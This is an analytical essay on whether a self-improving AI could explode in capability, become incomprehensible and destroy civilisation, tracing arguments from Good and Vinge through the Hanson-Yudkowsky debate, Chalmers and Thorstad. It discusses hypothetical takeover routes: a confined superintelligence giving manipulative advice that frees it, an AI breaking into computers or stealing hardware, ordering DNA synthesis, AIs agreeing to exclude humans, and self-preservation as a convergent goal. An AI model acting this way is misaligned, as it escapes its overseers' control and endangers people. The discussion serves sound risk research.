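# Would a self-improving AI become incomprehensible and destroy civilisation as a side effect?

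## The scenario, its terms and its origins, 1951 to 1993

The runaway AI scenario is a hypothesis in which an artificial intelligence (AI) improves itself, or designs its own successors, so quickly that its makers can no longer follow what it does. It pursues goals that differ from theirs and destroys civilisation as a by-product, the way builders destroy an ant colony on a construction site. Mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers and science-fiction writers developed the idea from the 1950s to the 2010s, and for nearly all of that time nobody had a machine on which to test any of it. AI companies now use their own systems for part of their research. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Ord (2026) gives examples that range from better training algorithms to code for new models.

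The scenario joins four claims:

1. AI research becomes self-reinforcing, because better AI systems speed up the research that produces still better ones.
2. The rise in capability is too fast for people to notice mistakes and correct them.
3. People cannot understand the resulting system.
4. The system's goals are foreign to its makers, and its pursuit of them destroys civilisation as a side effect.

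Each claim depends on some of the others, but any of them can fail on its own. AI systems could come to do all of AI research while progress ran at only twice its former pace, which would leave plenty of time for correction. People could be baffled by the result even if the rise took thirty years, or stay well informed through a rapid rise if the systems also became good at giving explanations that people could check. A system could improve quickly and be opaque but do no harm, because its goals matched those of its makers or it could not act on them.

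Someone who gives each of the four claims a 70 percent chance, assuming that the ones before it hold, gets 24 percent for all four together (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). That figure covers only this route to disaster. Powerful AI could also do great harm after a slow rise, or in the hands of people who fully understood it. Philosophical Disquisitions' *The Singularity Overview and Framework* (2012) divides the debate differently, into an explosion thesis, an unfriendliness thesis and an inevitability thesis. Speed and understanding are separate claims here because the evidence on each comes from different sources.

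The destruction in the fourth claim could mean the collapse of civilisation or human extinction. If governments, food supply, power grids and trade stopped working, billions might die, but some people would survive. An indifferent AI would have to do far more to cause extinction, since it would have to reach every scattered group able to feed itself, or ruin the surroundings on which the group lives. Some bad outcomes involve neither collapse nor extinction, and people would still be alive, perhaps even comfortable, but impotent or irrelevant. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) includes these outcomes when it describes the advocates' bad case as one in which AI systems could make humanity "extinct, impotent or irrelevant" at will.

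### Terms

Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do that research better. Ord counts the building of an entirely new system as well as a program rewriting its own code, and he includes cases where humans still do almost all of the work and cases where the gains soon stop. An intelligence explosion is a dramatic form of recursive self-improvement, in which AI-driven acceleration compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Self-sustaining acceleration is progress that keeps speeding up without additional human labour, computing power or other outside input.

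A superintelligence is an AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all domains. This is close to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of such systems, adopts Bostrom's definition in its *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*. In a hard takeoff, AI goes from roughly human level to superintelligence within days, weeks or a few months, too fast for society to respond. In a gradual takeoff, which many authors call slow, the same rise takes years and has visible effects on the world at each stage.

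An AI is misaligned when its goals differ from those its makers intended. It need not be hostile. MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, said the danger was that an AI might have other uses for scarce resources that humans need to survive. Incidental destruction is harm of this kind, caused in pursuit of another goal. Two claims usually support the prediction of such destruction. The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means, such as resources and self-preservation.

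People now apply these terms mostly to large language models. A developer starts with a network of billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and has it predict the next fragment of text across a huge amount of writing. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The developer then trains the model on examples of good answers and has it attempt tasks, reinforcing whatever led to results that people or automatic checks scored highly. Many models write out intermediate reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. To make an agent, the developer puts the model inside a program that runs in a loop. The model writes a command, such as a web search or a file edit, the program carries it out and returns the result, and the model writes the next command. Nobody sets the weights by hand, and working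 out a model's aims from them is at best a partly solved problem. For these systems, recursive self-improvement would mean agents that write the training code, run the experiments and select the data for the next model. The generation time is how long one such cycle takes, from one model to the next.

### From Turing to Good

In 1951 Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, twice raised the prospect of machines overtaking people. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) quotes a passage in which he said that thinking machines would probably soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should therefore expect the machines to take control at some stage. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes a milder passage, in which he allowed that people might keep the machines subservient by switching off the power at strategic moments, but thought that the human species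 should still feel greatly humbled. Neither passage describes machines designing other machines, so neither gives a reason for the overtaking to accelerate, and neither describes any deaths.

The British statistician I. J. Good supplied the missing mechanism in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a lecture at IBM (Good, 1959). He observed that people could put a good enough machine to work designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would then clearly occur. He thought it could end in utopia or in "the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled the problem, and that the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

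The version that later authors cite, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good 1966), came out of talks in 1962 and 1963. Good finished a first draft in April 1963 and amended it in May 1964, according to a note reprinted in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*. Scholars date the published paper to either 1965 or 1966. It begins by asserting that the survival of man depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, so it is not a warning against such machines.

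Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes every human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than any human could. If humans designed it, then it could design a machine better than itself. The new machine would be a better designer in turn, and the step would repeat, though Ord points out that Good left the repetition implicit. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention that people need make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

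Quotations of the passage often omit that condition, including those by the philosopher David Chalmers and by MIRI. The condition matters because, on Good's account, the method of control comes from the machine itself, so people need a machine that already cooperates before they know how to make it cooperate. They also need some way to judge whether its advice on controlling it is honest. Nothing in the argument up to that point makes either of these likely or unlikely, because the premises are about the machine's ability, while docility depends on its aims.

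Good's argument has a different kind of gap at the word "unquestionably". His premises establish that a machine that designs better than humans can build something better than humans could. They don't establish how much better it would be, or how difficult the next step would be. A better designer may find its next improvement harder than the previous designer found the last one, because the previous designer has already made the easier improvements. Chalmers (2010) reconstructs the argument premise by premise in *The Singularity* and calls the missing assumption the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

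Whether an intelligence explosion occurs depends on how the gains change from one generation of machines to the next. If each machine is 10 percent more intelligent than its designer, on some agreed scale, intelligence grows by a factor of nearly 14,000 in a hundred generations. Chalmers gives an example with diminishing returns, in which a gain of 10 percent leads to a gain of 5 percent in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Every machine in this endless sequence is more intelligent than its designer, but the total gain never passes about 21 percent. All the premises that Good stated can therefore hold without an explosion.

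There is some evidence that research normally has diminishing returns. Thorstad cites the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of inflation-adjusted research spending, which fell from over forty in the 1950s to under one in the 2000s. This doesn't settle the matter for AI, because AI systems that do AI research would, unlike drug researchers, become more capable with each discovery. The outcome depends on whether their capability grows faster than their problems get harder, which Good's argument doesn't establish.

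People would not be safe even if the explosion failed, though. Good defines his starting point as a machine that far surpasses every human. If someone built one, humans would share the world with machines that outclass them, even if its successors were barely better.

Chalmers, who defends the argument, makes three other concessions. First, machines might not do what they are capable of doing, because of a disaster, a lack of inclination or deliberate prevention. Second, by "soon" he means within decades, which is compatible with a gradual takeoff; a hard takeoff needs further argument. Third, the explosion need not be in general intelligence. It could be in any ability that can be used to improve itself, such as programming skill, and other abilities would then explode only so far as they rise along with that one. Chalmers finds this connection more plausible for the ability to do science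 than for the ability to be happy, and he lists the ability to take over the world among those for which it is an open question. A runaway increase in programming skill would therefore show that the self-reinforcement in the scenario can happen, but not that the system could overpower anyone.

### Solomonoff's doublings

Good gave no timetable for the explosion itself. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, tried to date the whole development and placed the arrival of self-improving AI between 1991 and 2045. Chalmers credits the same article with the argument for a "speed explosion", which is logically independent of Good's because the machines need only become faster, not cleverer. In this argument, computer speed doubles at regular intervals, and AI systems then take over the design of the computers they run on.

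The simplest numbers come from a restatement that Eliezer Yudkowsky, later one of the best-known writers on AI risk, published in 1996 and has since abandoned. Suppose that each doubling of speed takes two years of design work, counted in the designers' own time. When AI systems first match human designers, the doubling takes two calendar years. The designers then run twice as fast and fit the next two years of work into one calendar year. The doubling after that takes six months, the next three months, and the total time is

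2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 4 years.

| Doubling | Calendar time it takes | Years since the start | Speed (start = 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1st | 2 years | 2 | 2 |
| 2nd | 1 year | 3 | 4 |
| 3rd | 6 months | 3.5 | 8 |
| 5th | 6 to 7 weeks | 3.875 | 32 |
| 10th | 34 hours | 3.996 | 1,024 |
| 20th | 2 minutes | just under 4 | about 1 million |

Infinitely many doublings fit into four years. After *n* of them, 4 × (1 − 1/2ⁿ) years have gone by and speed is 2ⁿ times what it was. A smooth curve through these points is speed = 4/(4 − *t*), with *t* in years, and on that curve the rate of improvement equals a quarter of the speed squared. Growth models often use the general form

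rate of improvement = *k* × *A*ᵖ,

where *A* is capability or efficiency, *k* is a constant and *p* is the growth exponent. Here *p* is 2. At *p* = 1 growth is exponential, with a constant doubling time. Above 1 the doubling times shrink, and under this equation they shrink fast enough for *A* to reach infinity on a definite date.

Hardly anyone takes the infinity literally. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field does, and thinks such a model may describe part of a curve that must eventually bend. Chalmers concedes that physics sets limits, but adds that human thought is probably nowhere near them. The model is more useful for finding out which of its assumptions produce the infinity.

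One assumption is that every doubling takes the same amount of design work. For real computer chips it didn't. Thorstad reports an economic review by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues which found that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, so that the industry kept up the pace only with vastly more labour and capital. Over the roughly twenty-one doublings in that period, an eighteenfold rise in effort means that each doubling took about 14 percent more work than the last. The series still converges with this extra work, because the designers' speed doubles each time, but its limit moves from 4 years to about 4.7. It stops converging only if each doubling needs at least twice as much work as the one before. Modellers today express the same threshold as *r* = 1, where *r*, the returns to research effort, is the number of times software efficiency doubles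 for each doubling of research input.

The other assumption is much shakier. The sum works only if everything involved in making a faster computer speeds up along with the designers, and factories, deliveries and physical tests don't speed up just because the designers do. Ord points out that, in general, growth to infinity is impossible unless the generation time falls rapidly towards zero. How much this matters depends on where the generation time stops falling, which nobody could measure in 1985. If it can't go below one month, the series runs as before for five doublings, and after that speed doubles every month. This is only exponential growth, but it multiplies speed by about 4,000 each year, which is enough for a hard takeoff, so ruling out the infinity does little to rule out an intelligence explosion. If a new generation of hardware takes two years to build no matter how fast its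 designers think, there is no acceleration, and speed keeps doubling every two years as it did before the AI systems arrived.

### Vinge and the limits of foresight

The scenario's name, "singularity", has a longer history. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation in which John von Neumann spoke of technology approaching "some essential singularity", beyond which human affairs as people know them could not continue. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, applied the word to superhuman intelligence, first in a 1983 magazine piece and then at a symposium co-sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center in March 1993. In his symposium paper, *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly after. He said he would be surprised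 if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge accepted Good's runaway but thought that Good had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. For Vinge, the singularity is the point at which "our models must be discarded", presumably because anyone who could work out in advance what a far more intelligent designer will invent could have invented it already. Science-fiction writers had run into the singularity early, because those who tried to extrapolate technology honestly kept arriving at something they could not describe. Vinge thought the event that set it off would probably be unexpected, perhaps even to the researchers involved, and he could offer only analogies for the state of the world a month or two (or a day or two) later.

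But the claim that events after superhuman intelligence cannot be foreseen is weaker than it sounds. A club player facing a grandmaster can predict with great confidence who will win without being able to predict the grandmaster's moves. Similarly, someone who knows a very capable system's goal may foresee that the system will reach it without foreseeing how. Vinge also makes forecasts about the period after superhuman intelligence, for instance that strongly superhuman minds will be able to copy and merge parts of themselves and to communicate far faster than speech or writing allows.

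Vinge's distinction between weak and strong superhumanity is more useful here. A weakly superhuman mind, the kind the speed explosion produces, is a human-equivalent mind that runs very fast. A strongly superhuman mind differs in kind. Vinge illustrates the difference with a dog's mind run at very high speed, which might never arrive at one human insight even after a thousand years of a dog's experience. People could in principle follow a weakly superhuman system's reasoning step by step if they had a recording and enough years, but extra time might not help them follow the reasoning of a strongly superhuman one.

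Vinge says surprisingly little about extinction. He calls the physical extinction of the human race "one possibility" and immediately adds that it may not be the scariest. He then turns to how people treat animals and to a future in which machines of human ability serve as components in larger minds. He argues that nobody would stop the development in time, because each advance in automation brings such economic and military advantage that a ban only ensures that someone else gets there first, and because rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it less able than its unrestricted rivals. But he does not explain why a superhuman intelligence would harm people in the first place. By 1993 the scenario therefore included rapid, runaway self-improvement, machines that people could not understand, and a mention of human extinction. It did not yet include a worked-out argument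 that a machine might harm people through indifference while pursuing a goal they did not share.

The claim about incomprehension stayed vague for longer. *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998) collects posts from a September 1998 email-list debate, in which Vinge took part, about whether posthumans would be understandable. "Incomprehensible" can mean three things, and a system can be incomprehensible in one sense but not the others. An action is unpredictable if people cannot foresee it, unexplained if they cannot say afterwards why the system took it, and unverifiable if they cannot tell whether it is sound or harmful.

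An AI's output can be hard to predict or explain but easy to verify. Suppose an AI produces a proof that no mathematician anticipated, through a search that no mathematician can retrace. If each line follows from earlier ones by accepted rules, a simple program can verify the proof, and nobody needs to trust the AI. Conversely, a system might recommend the same economic policy every time someone asks and give clear reasons for it. Anyone can predict the recommendation and repeat the explanation, but for a decade it may be impossible to tell whether the policy does harm, or whether the stated reasons were the ones that produced the recommendation.

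The danger in the scenario comes mostly from people being unable to check a machine's advice. Vinge's wall is a claim about prediction, and people are often unable to predict advice, which is why they hire experts. Vinge also gives an example of advice that can't be checked, though he doesn't describe it that way. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed that people confine superhuman machines and examine their results before using them. In reply, Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house, with masters outside who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of their own time, he thought, the prisoners would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. The masters can read the advice and may well understand the reasons given for it, but they can't tell what following it will do. Good's condition has the same weakness, since a machine's instructions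 for controlling it are useful only to the extent that people can check them.

Vinge's prisoners think faster than their masters. The masters could reduce this advantage by slowing the prisoners down, or by having equally fast minds check their work, if they had any they trusted. Neither measure might be enough against a strongly superhuman mind. The masters would then have to rely on checking being easier than inventing. This is true of proofs, but by 1993 nobody had shown that it was also true of plans carried out in the world.

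## 2001 to 2013: the dispute over a sudden takeoff

Good's argument starts from a machine that already outdoes every human. In *General Intelligence and Seed AI* (2001), Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed starting with a seed AI, a program built to understand and rewrite its own workings, and to keep doing so with each improved version. At first it can be far less able than a person. The programmers do most of the improving early on, but the program takes over more of the work as it gets better, and eventually it no longer needs them. If this is possible, people could set off an intelligence explosion without knowing how to build a superintelligence, or even a mind as capable as their own.

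Yudkowsky made his fullest early case that this would happen suddenly in late 2008, when he debated the economist Robin Hanson on a blog they shared. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the posts. "Foom" is Yudkowsky's word for a rise that takes weeks or hours and leaves one AI far smarter than anything else. The two men agreed that machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century, and that some people should already be working out how to make it friendly. By Hanson's account, they disagreed most about the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful without warning. Hanson put that chance below 1 percent and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10 percent.

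In that scenario, the rise is fast and happens inside one project. Most critics objected to the speed. Hanson, who himself expected very fast growth at some point, objected mainly to the idea that all of it would happen inside one project.

### Yudkowsky's case for a hard takeoff

Yudkowsky began by distinguishing a process that makes improvements from the things it improves. Natural selection produced brains that did not redesign it, and people produced science and technology but could not rewire their own brains, so in both cases the improver stayed roughly the same while its products got better. An AI that rewrites its own way of thinking would end this separation, and he listed several reasons to expect abrupt jumps in its progress.

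In a cascade, one improvement makes a different one possible. Farming led to repeatable trade, trade led to records of debt, and those records led to writing. Yudkowsky guessed that something similar happened to human ancestors, with better models of other minds leading to language, language to politics, and politics to stronger selection for outwitting rivals. Natural selection need not have sped up at any point to produce what looks like a leap, because each step happened to make the next one possible. He admitted that it is very hard to predict which improvements will cascade.

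An insight is knowledge that makes a whole class of problems easier to solve, as calculus did in physics. Natural selection can only try small variations on what already exists, but someone who understands why a solution works can skip most candidates. Yudkowsky expected the takeoff to become really fast once an AI understood AI theory well enough to redesign itself in this way.

The nuclear pile is an example of a cycle, a process that feeds its output back into itself. A splitting uranium atom releases neutrons, some of which split other atoms. If each fission causes fewer than one further fission on average, the reaction dies away, and if it causes more than one, the reaction grows. In December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team was stacking layers of uranium and graphite in a court at the University of Chicago, and Fermi calculated that the pile would pass this threshold between the 56th and 57th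 layers. The team held the finished pile back with neutron-absorbing rods and then drew one out in stages. Each time the radiation rose and levelled off, until a last pull of twelve inches raised the average to 1.0006 further fissions per fission. The radiation then doubled every two minutes until Fermi shut the pile down. Someone who knew only how the pile had behaved at 0.9994 would have had no warning of this growth.

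In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) later added that about 0.6 percent of the neutrons come late, from the further decay of fission products. Without them the multiplication factor would have been 0.9946, so the reaction could grow only as fast as the late neutrons arrived, and Fermi had time to watch his instruments. If the other neutrons alone had brought the factor to 1.0006, the radiation would have doubled every tenth of a second, about 1,200 times as fast as it did at the same factor with the late neutrons. Once growth passes the threshold and sustains itself, the delay in the loop determines whether anyone can react. In AI research, chip factories and long training runs could cause a similar delay. Yudkowsky says that he intends no argument by analogy, and the pile can't show how long the delays in AI research would be.

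A self-improving AI is set apart by recursion, meaning that its improvements to itself can help it make further improvements. Suppose someone asks an AI to write a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. For a human programmer this is an ordinary problem, but an AI whose own memory runs on the old algorithm can install the new one and be slightly better at its next task, which may be another improvement to itself. Yudkowsky compared this to a bond. An investor who spends the interest gets the same sum every year, so the total grows in a straight line, *y* = *mt*. If the investor buys more bonds with the interest, growth depends on what has already accumulated, d*y*/d*t* = *my*, and becomes exponential. Yudkowsky used these equations to explain why he wouldn't extend past trends through a point where a new feedback loop begins, though he did not think such equations could describe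 a real self-improving AI.

Such a loop can also stop producing gains. Yudkowsky's example is an optimising compiler, a program that rewrites other programs to run faster. If it rewrites itself to run 20 percent faster and uses the time it saves to look for more savings, the second pass brings the total gain to 24 percent and the third to 24.8, but the total never passes 25. EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1980s, went further. It worked by rules of thumb, including rules for changing its rules, and it could change those too. It became champion at a war game called Traveller without having played a human before. Then it ran out of improvements, even though Lenat was helping it to prune its rules. In Yudkowsky's view, it was recursive but lacked insight.

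He concluded that a self-improving AI should either stall like EURISKO or explode, and that a gradual takeoff would need exactly the right law of diminishing returns. That follows if each improvement triggers a fixed number of further improvements, as in the pile, but not in general. If the rate of improvement is *k* × *A*ᵖ, any exponent *p* between 0 and 1 gives progress that neither stops nor explodes, so a gradual takeoff doesn't need an exact law. With *p* = 1/2, if the first doubling takes 10 months, the next three take about 14, 20 and 28 months. A low exponent doesn't guarantee safety, though, because with the same exponent, if the first doubling takes a day, the first ten take less than three months.

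### From chimpanzees to humans

Yudkowsky used human evolution to argue that returns would not diminish quickly. The human and chimpanzee lineages separated only a few million years ago, and by his figures they share 95 percent of their DNA and differ about fourfold in brain volume. Natural selection worked on the human line at a roughly constant rate, and the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step before it. Yet humans can build nuclear reactors, which no number of chimpanzees could do. He inferred that designing better minds had not become drastically harder up to the human level. He saw no reason for the difficulty to begin there, since humans are presumably just the first animals clever enough to build a technological civilisation.

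He was more cautious about the idea of a sharp threshold, where adding one last missing part turns a middling mind into a powerful one. He thought the evidence only "lightly suggests" this, because a few million years is long enough for many separate adaptations to add up.

Hanson answered that species boundaries are unusually hard to cross. Chimpanzees could not acquire the genes behind a better brain, so the advantage could spread only as humans spread. Humans copied whatever worked from one another. Another weakness of the inference is that it compares a chimpanzee with a member of a society that has accumulated knowledge for thousands of years. People with essentially modern brains lived as foragers for most of the history of the species, so a good part of the gap is due to culture. An AI could take in that culture by reading, so it might rise faster than humans did, but any rival AI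 could do the same.

Yudkowsky also thought that an AI could suddenly get hold of far more hardware. A program that was improving itself too slowly to matter might rent a large number of computers or break into poorly defended ones. Even if ten thousand times the computing power made it improve only ten times as fast, each later improvement would take effect on all the new machines. A program might spread to five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes, whereas the brains of human ancestors took about five million years to grow fivefold.

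### Hanson's case for many small innovations

Hanson asked readers to imagine a firm called UberTool, which plans to use its tools to improve its tools in secret until it can suddenly emerge and dominate most industries. Few investors would believe such a plan. The closest real case he knew was that of Douglas Engelbart, an engineer who explained in 1962 how computers could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson doubted that even a preview of modern software would have helped the team much, because a useful tool needs thousands of small improvements, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

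Yudkowsky replied that a computer mouse doesn't design better mice. Each improvement did too little to make the next one easier. This reply is fair, though limited. Engelbart's failure shows that a loop of improvement can be weak when it depends on human designers, and a seed AI would remove them from the loop.

Hanson's other evidence came from economic history. In *Economics of the Singularity* (2008), he estimated that the human economy doubled about every quarter of a million years under foraging, every 900 years under farming and every 15 years under industry. The growth rate rose more than 200-fold with the change to farming and about 60-fold with the change to industry. Another such jump would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. Hanson expected this change to take several years to arrive, most likely through emulations, computer simulations of particular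 human brains. Farming and industry both spread through imitation and trade, and neither let one tribe or firm get far ahead of everyone else. He thought the next transition would be shared in the same way, since information now leaks more easily and producers have more standards in common.

Three eras are a small sample. Yudkowsky objected that putting farming, industry and self-improving AI in one category came close to assuming the conclusion, since the same human brains had done the work in all the earlier cases. Hanson put the chance that the series would not continue roughly as before at between a quarter and a half. But he thought that anyone who relied on a new theory of optimisation should first show that it worked on familiar cases, as the economics of growth had.

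This dispute rested on a disagreement about what minds are made of. Hanson distinguished a system's architecture, the few features on which everything else depends, from its content, the many small, separable things it has learned. If content matters most and developers share it, the whole industry may grow very quickly without any one project pulling far ahead. To pull far ahead, a lone project would need many architectural insights in quick succession. Twenty insights that each doubled its power would make it about a million times more powerful, but Hanson estimated that taking over the world would require about sixty doublings. Yudkowsky answered that people would first spend some years bringing the AI to the critical point, and that much of the growth would come after it had advanced nanotechnology.

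Yudkowsky also said that his argument would still hold if the rise took two years rather than a week. That is no longer a hard takeoff, and Hanson pointed out that if the AI were visible after one year, the world might have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought that a project could keep a secret for two years.

Even if Hanson was entirely right on this point, people would not be safe. Yudkowsky noted that it is much easier to argue that AIs would keep pace with one another than that humans would keep pace with AIs. If humans fell behind, he argued, the AIs could agree among themselves to exclude people. Hanson replied that AIs would depend on property rights and similar institutions to keep the peace with each other, so they would not want to undermine those institutions by exterminating people.

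### How today's systems arose

Neither man foresaw large language models. Yudkowsky held that intelligence depends mostly on architecture, and architecture mostly on deep insight, so a small team with the right ideas could go a long way on modest data. When someone asked him whether he was using neural networks, he answered "I think emphatically not". He mocked proposals for building AI without understanding intelligence, including one to raise enough venture capital for a supercomputer as powerful as the brain and run the best available neural network on it. Developers later did something close to this. They took a general learning method, fed it an enormous amount of text and kept raising the computing budget. Most of them used the transformer, a network design that researchers at Google published in 2017, and several laboratories have stayed close enough to compete for the lead.

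Hanson made mistakes too. He dismissed as "pure fantasy" the idea that feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture could produce human-level intelligence. He was sympathetic to Cyc, Lenat's later project to give a computer common sense by entering facts by hand, and he expected emulations to come first. But he also told Yudkowsky that any AI would have to inherit big chunks of what humanity had already worked out, which is roughly what AI systems do when developers train them on human writing.

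Hanson was clearly closer to right about sharing. Yudkowsky thought that AIs with different designs would find it so hard to exchange what they had learned that each would usually start again from the raw data. In practice, some companies publish the weights of their trained models, others adapt those models for far less than the original cost, and developers train new models on the output of older ones. Yudkowsky did better on generality, since the leading models are general. He doubted that anyone could get humanlike performance at, say, biology research from a system that could not learn many other jobs as well, and he expected general systems where he took Hanson to expect a large population of specialists.

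On balance, the record favours Hanson's account of how AI would get this far. It is weaker evidence about the next stage, because the fast phase in Yudkowsky's account starts only when an AI can do AI theory for itself. Yudkowsky said it would count against his account if programmers could push an AI smoothly through and beyond the human range without setting off an intelligence explosion.

The size of a lead also depends on the speed of progress. If capability doubles every year, a laboratory three months ahead of its rivals is about 19 percent more capable. If it doubles every three weeks, the same three-month lead makes the laboratory about twenty times as capable. Laboratories that are close in capability today could end up far apart if the whole field sped up, unless ideas also leaked faster. Hanson's objection to a single winner is therefore strongest when progress is slow.

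### Chalmers's premises and Thorstad's objection

David Chalmers's 2010 paper made no use of foom, and laid out the older argument for philosophers as three premises and a conclusion:

1. There will be AI of at least human level before long, absent defeaters.
2. If there is such AI, there will soon afterwards be AI more intelligent than any human, absent defeaters.
3. If there is AI more intelligent than any human, there will soon afterwards be superintelligence, absent defeaters.
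4. Therefore there will be superintelligence before too long, absent defeaters.

A defeater is anything that stops the process. Chalmers uses "superintelligence" to mean something at least as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse, and his "before long" can mean centuries.

He supports the first premise by pointing out that evolution produced human intelligence without any foresight, and that people might copy a brain even if they never understood it. The second premise depends on how people build the first AI. If they use a method they can extend, such as machine learning, then better algorithms and more training should take AI past the human level. Ordinary reproduction also creates human-level intelligence, but parents can't extend it to produce greater intelligence.

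Most of the dispute is over the third premise, which depends on the proportionality thesis, the assumption missing from Good's argument. Chalmers thought the thesis might even be too cautious. He observed that Alan Turing was not very different from an average person, yet Turing designed a computer while the average person designs nothing of importance.

The example covers a single step, within the human range, taken before anyone had found the easiest ideas in computing. David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* disputes the assumption that later steps would bring proportional gains. He points to the falling productivity of research in fields such as drugs and chips, and to bottlenecks, since a process can't go much faster than its slowest indispensable part. He also argues that performance often rises far more slowly than the resources behind it. For example, exponential growth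 in computing power has brought only linear gains in fields such as computer chess.

Yudkowsky had discussed the chess case in 2008, long before Thorstad. A program that searches moves by brute force improves little with extra computing power, but human players seem to improve steadily with study because they learn the regularities of the game. A self-improving AI could change its algorithm as well as its hardware. This weakens an argument based on hardware alone, but it doesn't answer the worry that ideas get harder to find, because better algorithms are ideas too. Bottlenecks are a stronger objection to a hard takeoff than to Chalmers's argument, because he allows decades for each step.

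In a 2012 reply to his critics, Chalmers limited the proportionality thesis to systems "of certain class", wording that Yudkowsky quotes. The narrower thesis is easier to defend, because proportionality could carry AI far past the human level before failing. But Chalmers then needs a reason to think the class includes systems that far above the human level, and one comparison between Turing and an average person does not provide it.

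Growth can be endless without proportionality. Suppose that successive generations gain 10 percent, 5 percent, 3.3 percent, 2.5 percent and so on, with the *n*th generation gaining 10/*n* percent. Intelligence then grows without limit, but it takes about 600 generations to double. If each generation lasts a year, no one would call this an explosion. So a defender of the hard takeoff has to say how fast the gains shrink and how long a generation lasts, as well as whether growth ever stops.

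### Returns on reinvested cognitive work

In his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky put the question in economic terms. An AI can use its thinking to get more computing power, run faster or find better algorithms, each of which lets it do more thinking. He asked how much thinking it gains for the thinking it puts in. This differs from asking whether the economy will speed up. In Hanson's models, an economy full of emulations doubles within months, though it contains no mind smarter than a human. Yudkowsky borrowed the multiplication factor from nuclear reactors and described three cases.

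A factor below one leads to an "intelligence fizzle". The easy discoveries run out and each further one takes exponentially more work, so an AI that puts in an amount of work *w* gets back only log(*w*). If it puts in 1,000 units, it gets back about 6.9, and adding those to the original 1,000 hardly changes the return. In this scenario, people can build an artificial John von Neumann, but hardly anyone does, because it does less interesting work than the original and a million copies do only slightly more than one.

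If the figure is slightly above one, the result is an "intelligence combustion". AIs take over a growing share of the world's thinking, no single AI matters much against an economy of billions of people, and growth speeds up gradually. The economy's doubling time ends up between a month and a year. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, but noted that Hanson had not confirmed it.

An intelligence explosion occurs if the return on self-improvement is well above one. The first AI that can sustain its own improvement rewrites its software and buys or steals more hardware, so it doesn't have to wait for new chip factories. By the time these gains run out, it is clever enough to predict the structure of proteins. It emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, some of which deliver within 72 hours, uses the resulting molecules to build tiny factories, and soon makes much faster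 processors of its own.

Later events fit none of the three very well. Companies must multiply the computing power to keep language models improving fairly steadily, as in the argument for the fizzle, but they still find the models well worth building. In 2020 a specialised program from Google DeepMind largely solved the problem of predicting the structures of single proteins. People built it without any takeoff, so that step at least did not need the general superhuman intelligence that the story assumes.

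The last stage of the explosion depends on experiments, and greater intelligence doesn't make cells grow faster. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulated agents that search for useful discoveries by testing hypotheses one at a time. A more intelligent agent is more likely to pick a good hypothesis, but its tests take just as long. An agent that always chose the best option needed 9.4 units of time to finish when each test took one unit, and 902 when each test took a hundred. An agent that chose well 90 percent of the time was never more than nine times as fast as one that chose well 10 percent of the time.

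The ninefold limit arises because the model defines intelligence as a probability, which can't exceed one, and a real superintelligence might also devise quicker tests. The point about delay is stronger, and it makes the leap from proteins to a private chip industry within weeks look doubtful. But such delays would do little to slow an AI that is improving its own software, as Luuk accepts for purely digital work.

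Yudkowsky did not claim to know the factor. He thought nobody understood thinking well enough to make a calculation like Fermi's, but that people might still work out whether the factor was above or below one. He wanted each side to write down its curve of returns and say which historical observations would refute it. In 2013 AI did hardly any AI research, so all such observations were indirect, and he had to argue from the evolution of human ancestors, the progress of chess programs and the history of computer chips.

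## 2003 to 2018: why indifference could be enough, and the ant analogy

Even if the return on self-improvement is well above one, the arguments so far don't explain why a superintelligence would harm anyone. Between 2003 and 2012, Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that an AI could destroy civilisation without hating anybody. They argued that an AI with almost any goal would have reasons to take things that people need, and would take them unless the goal itself gave some weight to people.

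### The paperclip machine

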